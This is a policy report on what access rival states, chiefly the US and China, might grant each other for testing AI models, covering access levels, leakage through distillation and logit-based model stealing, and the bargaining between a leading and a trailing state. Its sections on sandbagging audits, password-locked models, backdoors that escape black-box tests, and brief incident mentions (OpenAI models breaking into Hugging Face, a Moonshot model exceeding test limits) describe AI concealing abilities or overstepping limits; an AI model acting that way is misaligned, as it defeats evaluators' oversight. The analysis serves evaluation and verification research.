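# What access to their AI models would rival states grant each other? Reciprocity between a leading and a trailing program

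## What model access is and what each level gives away

Model access is what an outside evaluator is allowed to do with an AI model to test it. The evaluator can be a company, a research group or a government, and its access can range from typing questions into the model to receiving a full copy of it.

Suppose one government announces that its newest model cannot plan a cyberattack on a power grid, and a rival wants to check this before signing any agreement that depends on it. The rival could ask to question the model, to watch its internal calculations, or to train it a little further and see whether the missing ability appears. Deeper access gives the rival better evidence but also brings it closer to having the model itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, states the general rule that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer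 to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and whoever has them can run and change the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or the developer's partners, and outsiders can use it only as a service, so the developer decides how much of the model others can examine.

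Leakage is whatever the evaluating side learns or copies beyond the question it came to answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses "leaks" in much the same sense, for any access beyond the narrow kind needed to check compliance, whether or not the public hears of it. This matters between states because a secret that reaches only one foreign government has still leaked.

Some governments already have staff for this kind of work. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act.

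Evaluators usually classify access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes these terms from software testing and lists the tests each level permits.

### Black-box access

With black-box access, the evaluator can send inputs to the model and read its outputs, but can't see what happens in between. This is enough to run standard tests, try hand-written prompts meant to make the model misbehave, and search automatically for inputs that make it fail.

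But an official evaluator would want more than a paying customer gets. A model that declines to plan an attack may be unable to do it, or may only have learned to refuse. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts as black-box access several extras that can help an evaluator tell which. These include a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse, and the ability to switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. They also include versions saved earlier in training and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer.

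Black-box tests can show that a failure exists but not that it is absent, and the government's power-grid claim is that it is absent. If the model produces a working attack plan, the claim is false, but if it fails to produce one on a thousand questions, the evaluator has learned only about those questions. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. A host that knows the questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with backdoors (hidden triggers that switch a model into different behavior), predicts that black-box tests will miss even basic ones.

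Access at this level mainly leaks a model's abilities, through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs so that the second model takes on some of those abilities. The method is common and legitimate, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. Developers object when a competitor does it without permission. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, six Chinese firms have drawn billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models since at least late 2024. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between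 May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Chinese commentators reject the charge. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who attributed an earlier round of accusations to American anxiety about losing technological dominance.

Those campaigns used ordinary customer access. A host could cap the number of queries an inspector sends, but the cap would have to be fairly tight, since Anthropic also found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. The campaigns mostly targeted chains of thought, which Claude now summarizes to make stolen transcripts less useful. One Chinese developer gave up on extracting cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model because the safeguards spoiled the results. An inspector given the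 official evaluator's extra access, with raw chains of thought and the filters switched off, would face neither obstacle. So a foreign inspector's access may well give away more than the public service does, even though both are called black-box access.

### Grey-box access

Grey-box access adds limited access to the model's internals. The evaluator may see the probability the model gives to each possible next token, or some of its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Or the evaluator may fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) within limits.

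An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities needs far fewer samples. An answer that the model would give once in ten thousand tries will probably not turn up in a few hundred, but the evaluator can calculate its probability directly. Fine-tuning is more useful for the power-grid question. Developers often try to train dangerous knowledge out of a model, but the knowledge can remain. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested several methods of suppressing hazardous biological knowledge in language models and found that the knowledge could be brought back after every one. Fine-tuning was especially effective at restoring it. A government could therefore sincerely believe that its model lacks an ability and be wrong, and questioning the model might not reveal the error.

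Experts disagree about how to classify fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues put it above grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and as white-box only if the evaluator also chooses the training objective. In this report, limited fine-tuning counts as grey-box and free fine-tuning as white-box. Two delegations could agree on "grey-box access" and mean different things, so negotiators would do better to list the permitted tests.

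Token probabilities reveal something about a model's design. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on commercial services that exposed some information about those probabilities. A language model first computes a hidden state of *h* numbers, then multiplies it by a matrix, its final layer, to get a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. The list of scores can vary in only *h* independent ways, however long it is. Someone who collects enough of these lists can work out *h*, the model's width, and then the final layer itself, up to a mathematical transformation. This cost under $20 for two small OpenAI models, and OpenAI and Google changed their services afterwards. The final layer is a small part of a model and can't be run on its own, but width is often related to total size, which developers prefer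 to keep secret.

An evaluator who fine-tunes the model learns which training examples bring back a dangerous ability and which tricks get past the safeguards. That knowledge could be useful against the same model once it is on the market.

### White-box access

White-box access means full use of the weights, activations and gradients, including unrestricted fine-tuning. Gradients show how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly, so someone looking for inputs that make the model fail can use them to guide the search instead of guessing, as they would have to with black-box access.

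The evaluator can also study what the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may pander to its user's politics. Black-box tests can only accumulate cases in which it does not. If a classifier cannot predict from the model's internal states whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence, because the model seems to lack the information it would need to pander. The power-grid claim calls for this kind of evidence, which bears on whether something is absent. Such evidence still falls short of proof, and Casper and colleagues described thorough analysis of large models as an open challenge.

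Access to a model's weights could give away everything. A state that has copied the weights can run the model, remove its safeguards and build on it for as long as it likes, and the host cannot take the copy back.

Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate level, "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any process on the weights but cannot copy them. The host still has to monitor the outputs, because some combinations of weights and activations would let the evaluator reconstruct the model. For tests between states, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors work in a well-secured data center that both sides trust. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also prefer on-site evaluation but call it unfeasible at present. They list nation-states among the serious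 threats to a remote evaluation, and in the power-grid case the evaluator would be a nation-state.

### When the host may be cheating

A rival has to consider that the host may have trained the model to conceal what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used a contest to test whether evaluators would notice. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion.

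The evaluating team first spent up to 160 person-hours questioning the five models, reading transcripts and examining activations. It classified only one correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. With fine-tuning and up to 80 more hours, it caught the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a jump in scores did not prove sandbagging.

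That may be good enough for the power-grid claim, because the rival needs to know what the model can do at its best, not whether the host lied. But the rival also needs a correct demonstration of the task, because fine-tuning on examples from other tasks did not work. For a cyberattack, it would need a sample of the kind of attack it fears and would have to train the host's model on it, quite possibly on the host's computers. In the contest, a stronger model supplied the samples. A state without one would have to rely on human experts. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from one team of evaluators and ten models, including those in a trial round. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked abilities may be easier to bring out than abilities hidden in other ways.

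*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades whole audits, partly by how much their findings depend on the audited company's word. Only the highest of its four "AI Assurance Levels" lets auditors rule out material deception, and Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible in January 2026. If that is right, even a state with white-box access would have to take some of its rival's claims on trust.

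### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues separate three dimensions of access: how deeply an evaluator may look into the model, what information about the model they receive, and how much time they have. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, fitted to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each level includes what the levels below it grant. These access levels are unrelated to the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues.

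| Level | Access to the model | Information, with examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, raw chains of thought and filters that the evaluator can switch off | Minimal: the developer's standing instructions to the model, topics excluded from the training data, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, control over sampling | Substantial: settings for tools and for running the model, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
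| AL3 | White-box: all activations and gradients, fine-tuning toward any objective, direct access to the filters | Comprehensive: a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 business days |

A real offer can combine elements from different rows. A government that considers its training methods its most important secret might let inspectors fine-tune the model and read its token probabilities for a month, but tell them nothing about its training data. Charnock and colleagues suggest the same combination of deep model access and limited information for companies worried about their intellectual property.

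The opposite offer, extensive documentation with only black-box access, helps the evaluator less than it may seem to. Charnock and colleagues note that backdoors remain very hard to find with black-box access, even for someone who has the entire dataset. Extra model access is also of little use without enough time to use it. An evaluator can substitute a little of one dimension for another, for instance by using token probabilities to get reliable results from fewer samples, but cannot make up for the lack of one dimension with more of another.

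Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is feasible for leading companies now, and that existing safeguards such as secure interfaces and non-disclosure agreements can handle most of the remaining risk. This seems to apply poorly to rival states. A non-disclosure agreement works because a court can punish an auditor who breaks it. Inspectors from a rival power report to a government that the host's courts cannot reach, and that may have sent them partly to gather information. Nearly all the protection would therefore have to come from technical and physical safeguards.

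### Equal in kind and equal in value

When two states open their models to each other, "reciprocity" can mean that both grant the same level of access, such as AL1 for AL1 (equal in kind), or that both gain about equally (equal in value).

If two states' models are about equally capable, granting each other the same level of access may also be an exchange of equal value. It may not be if one state's best models are more capable. With black-box access on both sides, the trailing state could distill from a model stronger than its own, while the leading state could distill only from a weaker one. To make the exchange equal in value, the trailing state might have to open its model further than the leading state does.

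## What the United States, China and the safety institutes have conceded so far

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has publicly agreed to let the other test its models. The two governments have agreed to discuss AI and to set up a channel for incidents, and the United States has said it expects to trade advice on testing. Most access so far has been given by American companies to the American and British governments. The closest precedent for access between rivals came in 2025, when the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

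| Parties | Date | Level of access | Timing | Did access run both ways? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China: Geneva talks | May 2024 | None | – | – |
| US and China: agreement to hold a dialogue | May 2026 | None | – | – |
| US and China: dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | None | – | – |
| US and China: expected exchange of testing practices | November 2026 | None (methods only) | – | – |
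| Anthropic and OpenAI to the US and British institutes | Late 2024 | Black-box | Before release | No |
| Anthropic and OpenAI to the same institutes, for tests of safeguards | 2025 | Black-box, with some safeguards off | Before and after release | No |
| International network of institutes: first joint exercise | November 2024 | Weights already public | After release | No state had to grant any |
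| OpenAI and Anthropic | Summer 2025 | Black-box, with some safeguards relaxed | After release | Yes |

### The United States and China

The United States and China first held talks on AI in May 2024, behind closed doors in Geneva, after Presidents Biden and Xi had met the year before. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the two sides exchanged views on safety and risk management. The Americans also complained about misuse of AI by China and others, and the Chinese about American "restrictions and pressure". Neither government announced any commitment, about models or otherwise.

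The two sides seem to have wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American team, under the National Security Council and the State Department, treated the talks as a way to manage a specific risk. China saw them more as one way to support the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks. A government with China's aim can count a meeting as a success even if nobody learns anything about a model.

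The talks resumed after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but gave no details of what the dialogue would do.

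By July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was due to lead the American delegation. Quartz (2026) reported that China wanted technical rather than political talks and had not yet decided which ministries to send. Technical talks could in principle include testing. But when the two sides met in New York on September 20, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) named Bessent and the US Trade Representative, along with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who led the Chinese side in the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Trade negotiators can agree on the terms of an inspection, but they would need specialists to work out what inspectors could do with a model.

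The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists several AI incidents from that summer, including a break-in by OpenAI models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model from the Chinese company Moonshot had also acted outside the intended limits of a safety test. Each country might therefore want to hear quickly about the behavior of the other's models. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system in New York for AI incidents that threaten national security.

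#### The September texts

Xi visited Washington a few days later, and each government then published its own account of the results. The American one is a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its passage on AI has three parts:

- a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which the two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits"
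- a next exchange by November 2026
- a communication channel between the two countries for "SI incidents"

"Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI, not a claim about how capable the models are. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government's version uses "AI" throughout. It also sets the next exchange for "in" November instead of "by" November. Otherwise the two versions, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents side by side, match closely.

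Neither passage grants access to a model or mentions testing, developers or the safety institutes. The full Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), devotes one of its eight items to AI.

Even the incident channel is vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese model broke into an American hospital's computers, Beijing could use the channel to warn Washington, which might be valuable. But Washington would have no right to examine the model and would learn only what Beijing chose to tell it.

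The commitments are also informal. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published shortly before the fact sheet, reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The fact sheet hardly changes that, since it reports what the leaders agreed and is not a treaty. By contrast, the two countries plan a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication for their militaries, according to Xinhua. The informal steps on AI may still matter later. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups, which could help keep disputes from escalating.

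The word "reciprocity" appears often in these exchanges. In May the two presidents agreed to base relations on "fairness and reciprocity", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), and the Chinese list in September included a similar phrase. The two governments have given the word a definite meaning in trade, where each plans to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods. They have not defined it for AI, which would be harder because there is no obvious unit for measuring access to a model.

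Some American officials are wary of going much further. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Taken literally, this does not rule out mutual testing, which two states could arrange without a global body, but it suggests the White House would resist a permanent international inspectorate.

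#### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent came closest to the subject of model access in a speech in New York on November 10, when he said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was describing an expectation rather than an agreement, and it concerned how each country tests its own models. An American official could explain how to test whether a model can plan a cyberattack without giving a Chinese official access to any American model.

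Such an exchange could still be useful, because if both governments test for the same abilities in similar ways, each can understand the other's results, though it has to trust that they are true. But two states that hope to inspect each other one day would do better to share only their general methods and keep some of the exact test questions secret.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report on the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention testing practices or a session of the new dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place.

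In the same interview, Bessent argued that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. While the two governments were discussing how to test models, the US Commerce Department had just tightened restrictions on China's access to the advanced chips that run them, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. The same administration seems unlikely to offer Chinese inspectors much access to the models themselves without a large concession in return.

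The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Unresolved tariff issues will probably take up much of that meeting. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thought the two sides might prefer to show results on something relatively easy, such as farm trade, rather than on contentious subjects such as AI.

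#### What talking can reveal

Talks can reveal information about a state's AI program even without access to its models. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials believe safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China presumably hopes to learn similar things about the United States, so both sides have reason to attend but say little.

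Experts outside government can be more specific. At a meeting in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 American and Chinese participants discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). The official incident channel lacks shared definitions of this kind. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the survival of Brookings' unofficial dialogue with Chinese experts to mutual interest, not mutual trust. That is mildly encouraging for access agreements, which would also have to work without much trust. But a government would risk far more by opening a real model to a rival than experts do by discussing a hypothetical incident.

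### The American and British institutes

Allies have gone much further. In April 2024 the United States and Britain agreed that their AI safety institutes (now CAISI and UK AISI) would develop tests together. They planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model and considered exchanging staff. Access to closed models came separately from the companies that owned them, including through agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the American institute that August.

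The two institutes then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results in November and December 2024. They examined what each model could do in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. Both exercises relied mainly on black-box access.

By 2025 the institutes were getting more access than customers get. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had given UK AISI helpful-only models, switched off some protections for the institute's testers and let them read the reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. Anthropic said it had given the two institutes versions of its models with varying amounts of protection, including none. Charnock and colleagues count much the same extras as black-box access. In 2026 UK AISI was still testing American models before their release.

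Britain gives nothing of the same kind in return, because it has no developer of its own that competes with the leading American ones. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American. Britain mainly offers skilled testers and good tools, such as Inspect, the testing software UK AISI released publicly in 2024. When British testers find a way around a model's safeguards, they also tell the developer, who can fix it.

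So one side can give access for years without receiving any, if the other side does work in return. Rivals would find this arrangement hard to copy. A Chinese institute could offer to look for flaws in an American model, and might be very good at it, but the Americans couldn't know whether it had reported every flaw it found, and it would be most tempted to withhold the most valuable ones.

### The international network of institutes

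In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. Its founding members included Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, but not China.

For their first joint exercise, several institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta. The model is open-weight, so no government or company had to grant access that the public lacked. A second exercise, in early 2025, used two more open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, to compare tests in different languages.

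The main purpose of the exercises was to find out whether different institutes would get the same results. The first showed that small differences in method could change a model's score. This makes Bessent's proposed exchange look more worthwhile, since two governments could honestly test the same model and disagree about what it can do. The United States and China could run a similar exercise on an open-weight model without either giving the other access to a closed one.

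### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers, but in the summer of 2025 each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results that August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company gave the other access through the services that paying developers use, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed so that they would not block the tests.

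Each company found weaknesses in the other's models. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, but also gave fewer wrong answers. An outside tester with its own methods can evidently be useful even when it is a competitor. Both companies accepted some embarrassment in exchange for that testing.

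In this exchange, the two companies gave each other the same kind of access, and its value was probably roughly equal because their models were of broadly similar ability. Each company also gave up little, since all the models were already on sale and the other could have learned a good deal about them without permission. Neither handed over weights or gave access to an unreleased model.

Even so, the companies kept safety testing separate from other uses. At the start of August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. A state could also cut off a rival's inspectors, as long as the model stayed on the state's own computers. It would have more trouble enforcing terms of service than an American company, which can take another American company to court.

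## What the same access is worth to a leading and a trailing state

OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's models on equal terms partly because neither company was far ahead. When one state's models are clearly better, that state gives up more than its rival does by granting the same level of access, and gains less in return.

Let I be the value of what a state learns by testing its rival's models, and L the value of what it loses by letting the rival test its own. A state should accept a swap if I is greater than L.

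Part of I is assurance, such as finding out whether the rival's model can plan an attack on a power grid. The rest is whatever the inspectors can take home and use, which the rival counts as leakage. L should include only losses that the swap itself causes, so giving inspectors something their state can already get through an ordinary customer account adds nothing to L. A government whose model is harmless may even welcome testing, since it lets a suspicious rival confirm this.

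### Why testing costs the leading state more

The leading state's L rises steeply with the level of access, because inspectors could take home answers to distill at first, then ways around the safeguards, and finally the model itself. At each level, they could learn things their own country's developers have not worked out.

The leading state's inspectors would learn less of this kind, but probably something. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, some researchers pointed to its technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

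A host could allow questions only on harmless subjects, but this may not protect it much. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes research in which models distilled from a leading model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work, even when the collected exchanges contained little about either subject. General reasoning ability seems to carry over from one subject to another, and the distilled models do not inherit the original model's safeguards.

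### The distillation accusations

The best evidence of how much a trailing program wants even black-box access comes from accusations by American developers and officials against Chinese companies in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. By September, it was accusing seven Chinese developers, and most of its counts were much higher.

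| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Up to February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Up to February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Up to February 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
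| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |

The periods differ, and Anthropic may have become better at spotting this traffic, so the table doesn't show how fast the practice grew.

The companies sometimes used questions written by others. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from outside vendors. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

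NSA, CISA and FBI went further in their September advisory, calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and writing that it had made development much faster and cheaper. They also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry had already claimed in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

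TechInformed found no public response from the three companies that Anthropic accused in February. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that four of the companies in the September advisory did not immediately answer a request for comment.

In July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. One Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable became public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. These dates don't rule out distillation. Fable had already been available for a few days in June, before an American export order led Anthropic to withdraw it (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). A developer can also add distilled data late in training.

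But the American account has problems too. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Moonshot had taken significant Fable data. Yet that same month Anthropic mentioned only one distillation case involving Fable or its more restricted Mythos models, apparently Zhipu's failed attempt. The agencies also listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, although GPT-5 came out that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September.

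Large-scale distillation probably did happen, though outsiders can't check Anthropic's traffic logs and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic gave specific details, such as account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The Chinese side denies the charges but also defends the practice, so its replies don't settle how much distillation took place.

How much the distillation helped is far less certain, because a count of exchanges measures effort rather than benefit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that China can "never get ahead" by distilling American models, ABC News reported. Narrowing a gap this way does seem easier than reversing it.

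Critics also dispute that distillation is theft. Some experts Shen cited pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted. Anthropic would also be in an awkward position as a plaintiff, because it paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries, according to Fortune (2026). These objections matter a good deal in court, but they don't affect L, which depends only on whether the rival becomes stronger.

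If Chinese companies already take this much, official inspectors might add little to the loss. An inspection team that sent 100,000 queries would collect less than a thousandth as many exchanges as those attributed to Alibaba alone. For a model already on sale, most of the added loss would come from the official evaluator's extra privileges. The loss would be larger for a model that the public can't use. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the public, so official access would give a rival something it apparently could not get before.

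### What the trailing state risks

The trailing state has fewer abilities worth copying, but it may have weaknesses to hide. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, a former American export control attaché in Beijing who values talks for what they reveal, also spoke of learning how to exploit China's vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to be careful about inspections, which would show much more than talks do. The Soviet Union had a similar worry in 1955, when it refused mutual overflights.

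Test results can also be used to argue for restrictions. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites this result and calls for tighter controls on China's access to chips. Inspectors who saw training records might learn whether a developer had used chips that the United States bars from China, or find traces of distillation.

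A state can also reveal information by testing a rival's model on the rival's computers. Anthropic found surveillance data about a single person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, among the requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude. The user, who Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, believed the data was going to a Chinese model. Trained inspectors would be more careful, but if Chinese inspectors tested an American model's ability to carry out a cyberattack, the Americans might still learn which attacks China fears and how much it knows about them.

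MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that they believe allow American surveillance.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented and only illustrate how gains and losses might vary with the level of access. They use the same unit of value for both states.

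| Level of access | Leading state's I | Leading state's L | Trailing state's I | Trailing state's L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Grey-box | 4 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| White-box | 5 | 12 | 15 | 3 |

A state's I depends on the access it receives, and its L on the access it gives. If both states give black-box access, I − L is 2 − 1 = +1 for the leading state and 3 − 1 = +2 for the trailing state, so both should accept. Some other swaps work out as follows.

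| Leading state gives | Trailing state gives | Leading state's net gain | Trailing state's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Black-box | +1 | +2 |
| Grey-box | Grey-box | −1 | +6 |
| White-box | White-box | −7 | +12 |
| Black-box | Grey-box | +3 | +1 |
| Black-box | White-box | +4 | 0 |
| Grey-box | White-box | 0 | +5 |

Equal access suits both states only at the black-box level. The leading state would refuse equal grey-box access, even though the two states together would gain more from it (5 instead of 3).

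One solution is for the trailing state to give more access than it receives. If it gives grey-box access and receives black-box access, both states gain. Giving white-box access would reduce the trailing state's gain to zero, so it would have no reason to go that far.

The other solution is a side payment. Equal grey-box access leaves the leading state worse off by 1 and the trailing state better off by 6, so both gain if the trailing state pays the leading state between 1 and 6. Equal white-box access would need a payment between 7 and 12. The combined gain would still be 5, so the two states would take a much bigger risk for no more total benefit.

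These results are sensitive to the numbers. If distillation is more damaging than assumed, so that the leading state loses 3 instead of 1 by granting black-box access, it would refuse even an equal black-box swap. It would still gain 1 by giving black-box access in exchange for grey-box access. But the trailing state would refuse that swap if it feared exposure more and put its grey-box loss at 4 instead of 2. Each side's estimate of its own L can therefore decide which deals are possible, and neither side can easily check the other's estimate.

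### What could serve as payment

The compensation has to go from the trailing state to the leading one, which rules out advanced chips because they would go the other way. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose a related bargain in which the United States would let China have more powerful chips and China would restrain its open-source models.

China could offer something unrelated to AI in return, such as lower tariffs, larger purchases of American goods or secure supplies of rare-earth minerals. Trade officials already lead the AI dialogue, so they could combine the two subjects fairly easily. But American farmers might receive most of the benefit while a few AI developers bore the loss.

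A crackdown on unauthorized distillation would be more directly useful. Many Chinese users reach American models through overseas proxy services, which, according to MacCarthy, the Chinese authorities implicitly tolerate. Beijing could presumably restrict these services without admitting that Chinese companies had done anything wrong, and American developers could partly check the results in their own traffic. But if distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, China might lose more by stopping it than it would gain from the inspections.

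The trailing state could also compensate the leading state by granting deeper access than it receives. In the example, though, the leading state only breaks even if it gives grey-box access and gets white-box access in return, so the trailing state would have to add something.

Even when a suitable payment exists, the two states have to agree on its size. The leading state has a reason to exaggerate its losses, and the trailing state has a reason to play down what it would learn. The longer the agreement is meant to last, the more each can gain by holding out for better terms.

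### Relative gains

With equal black-box access, the leading state gains 1 and the trailing state gains 2. Both are better off, but the leading state's advantage shrinks. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether states refuse deals for this reason.

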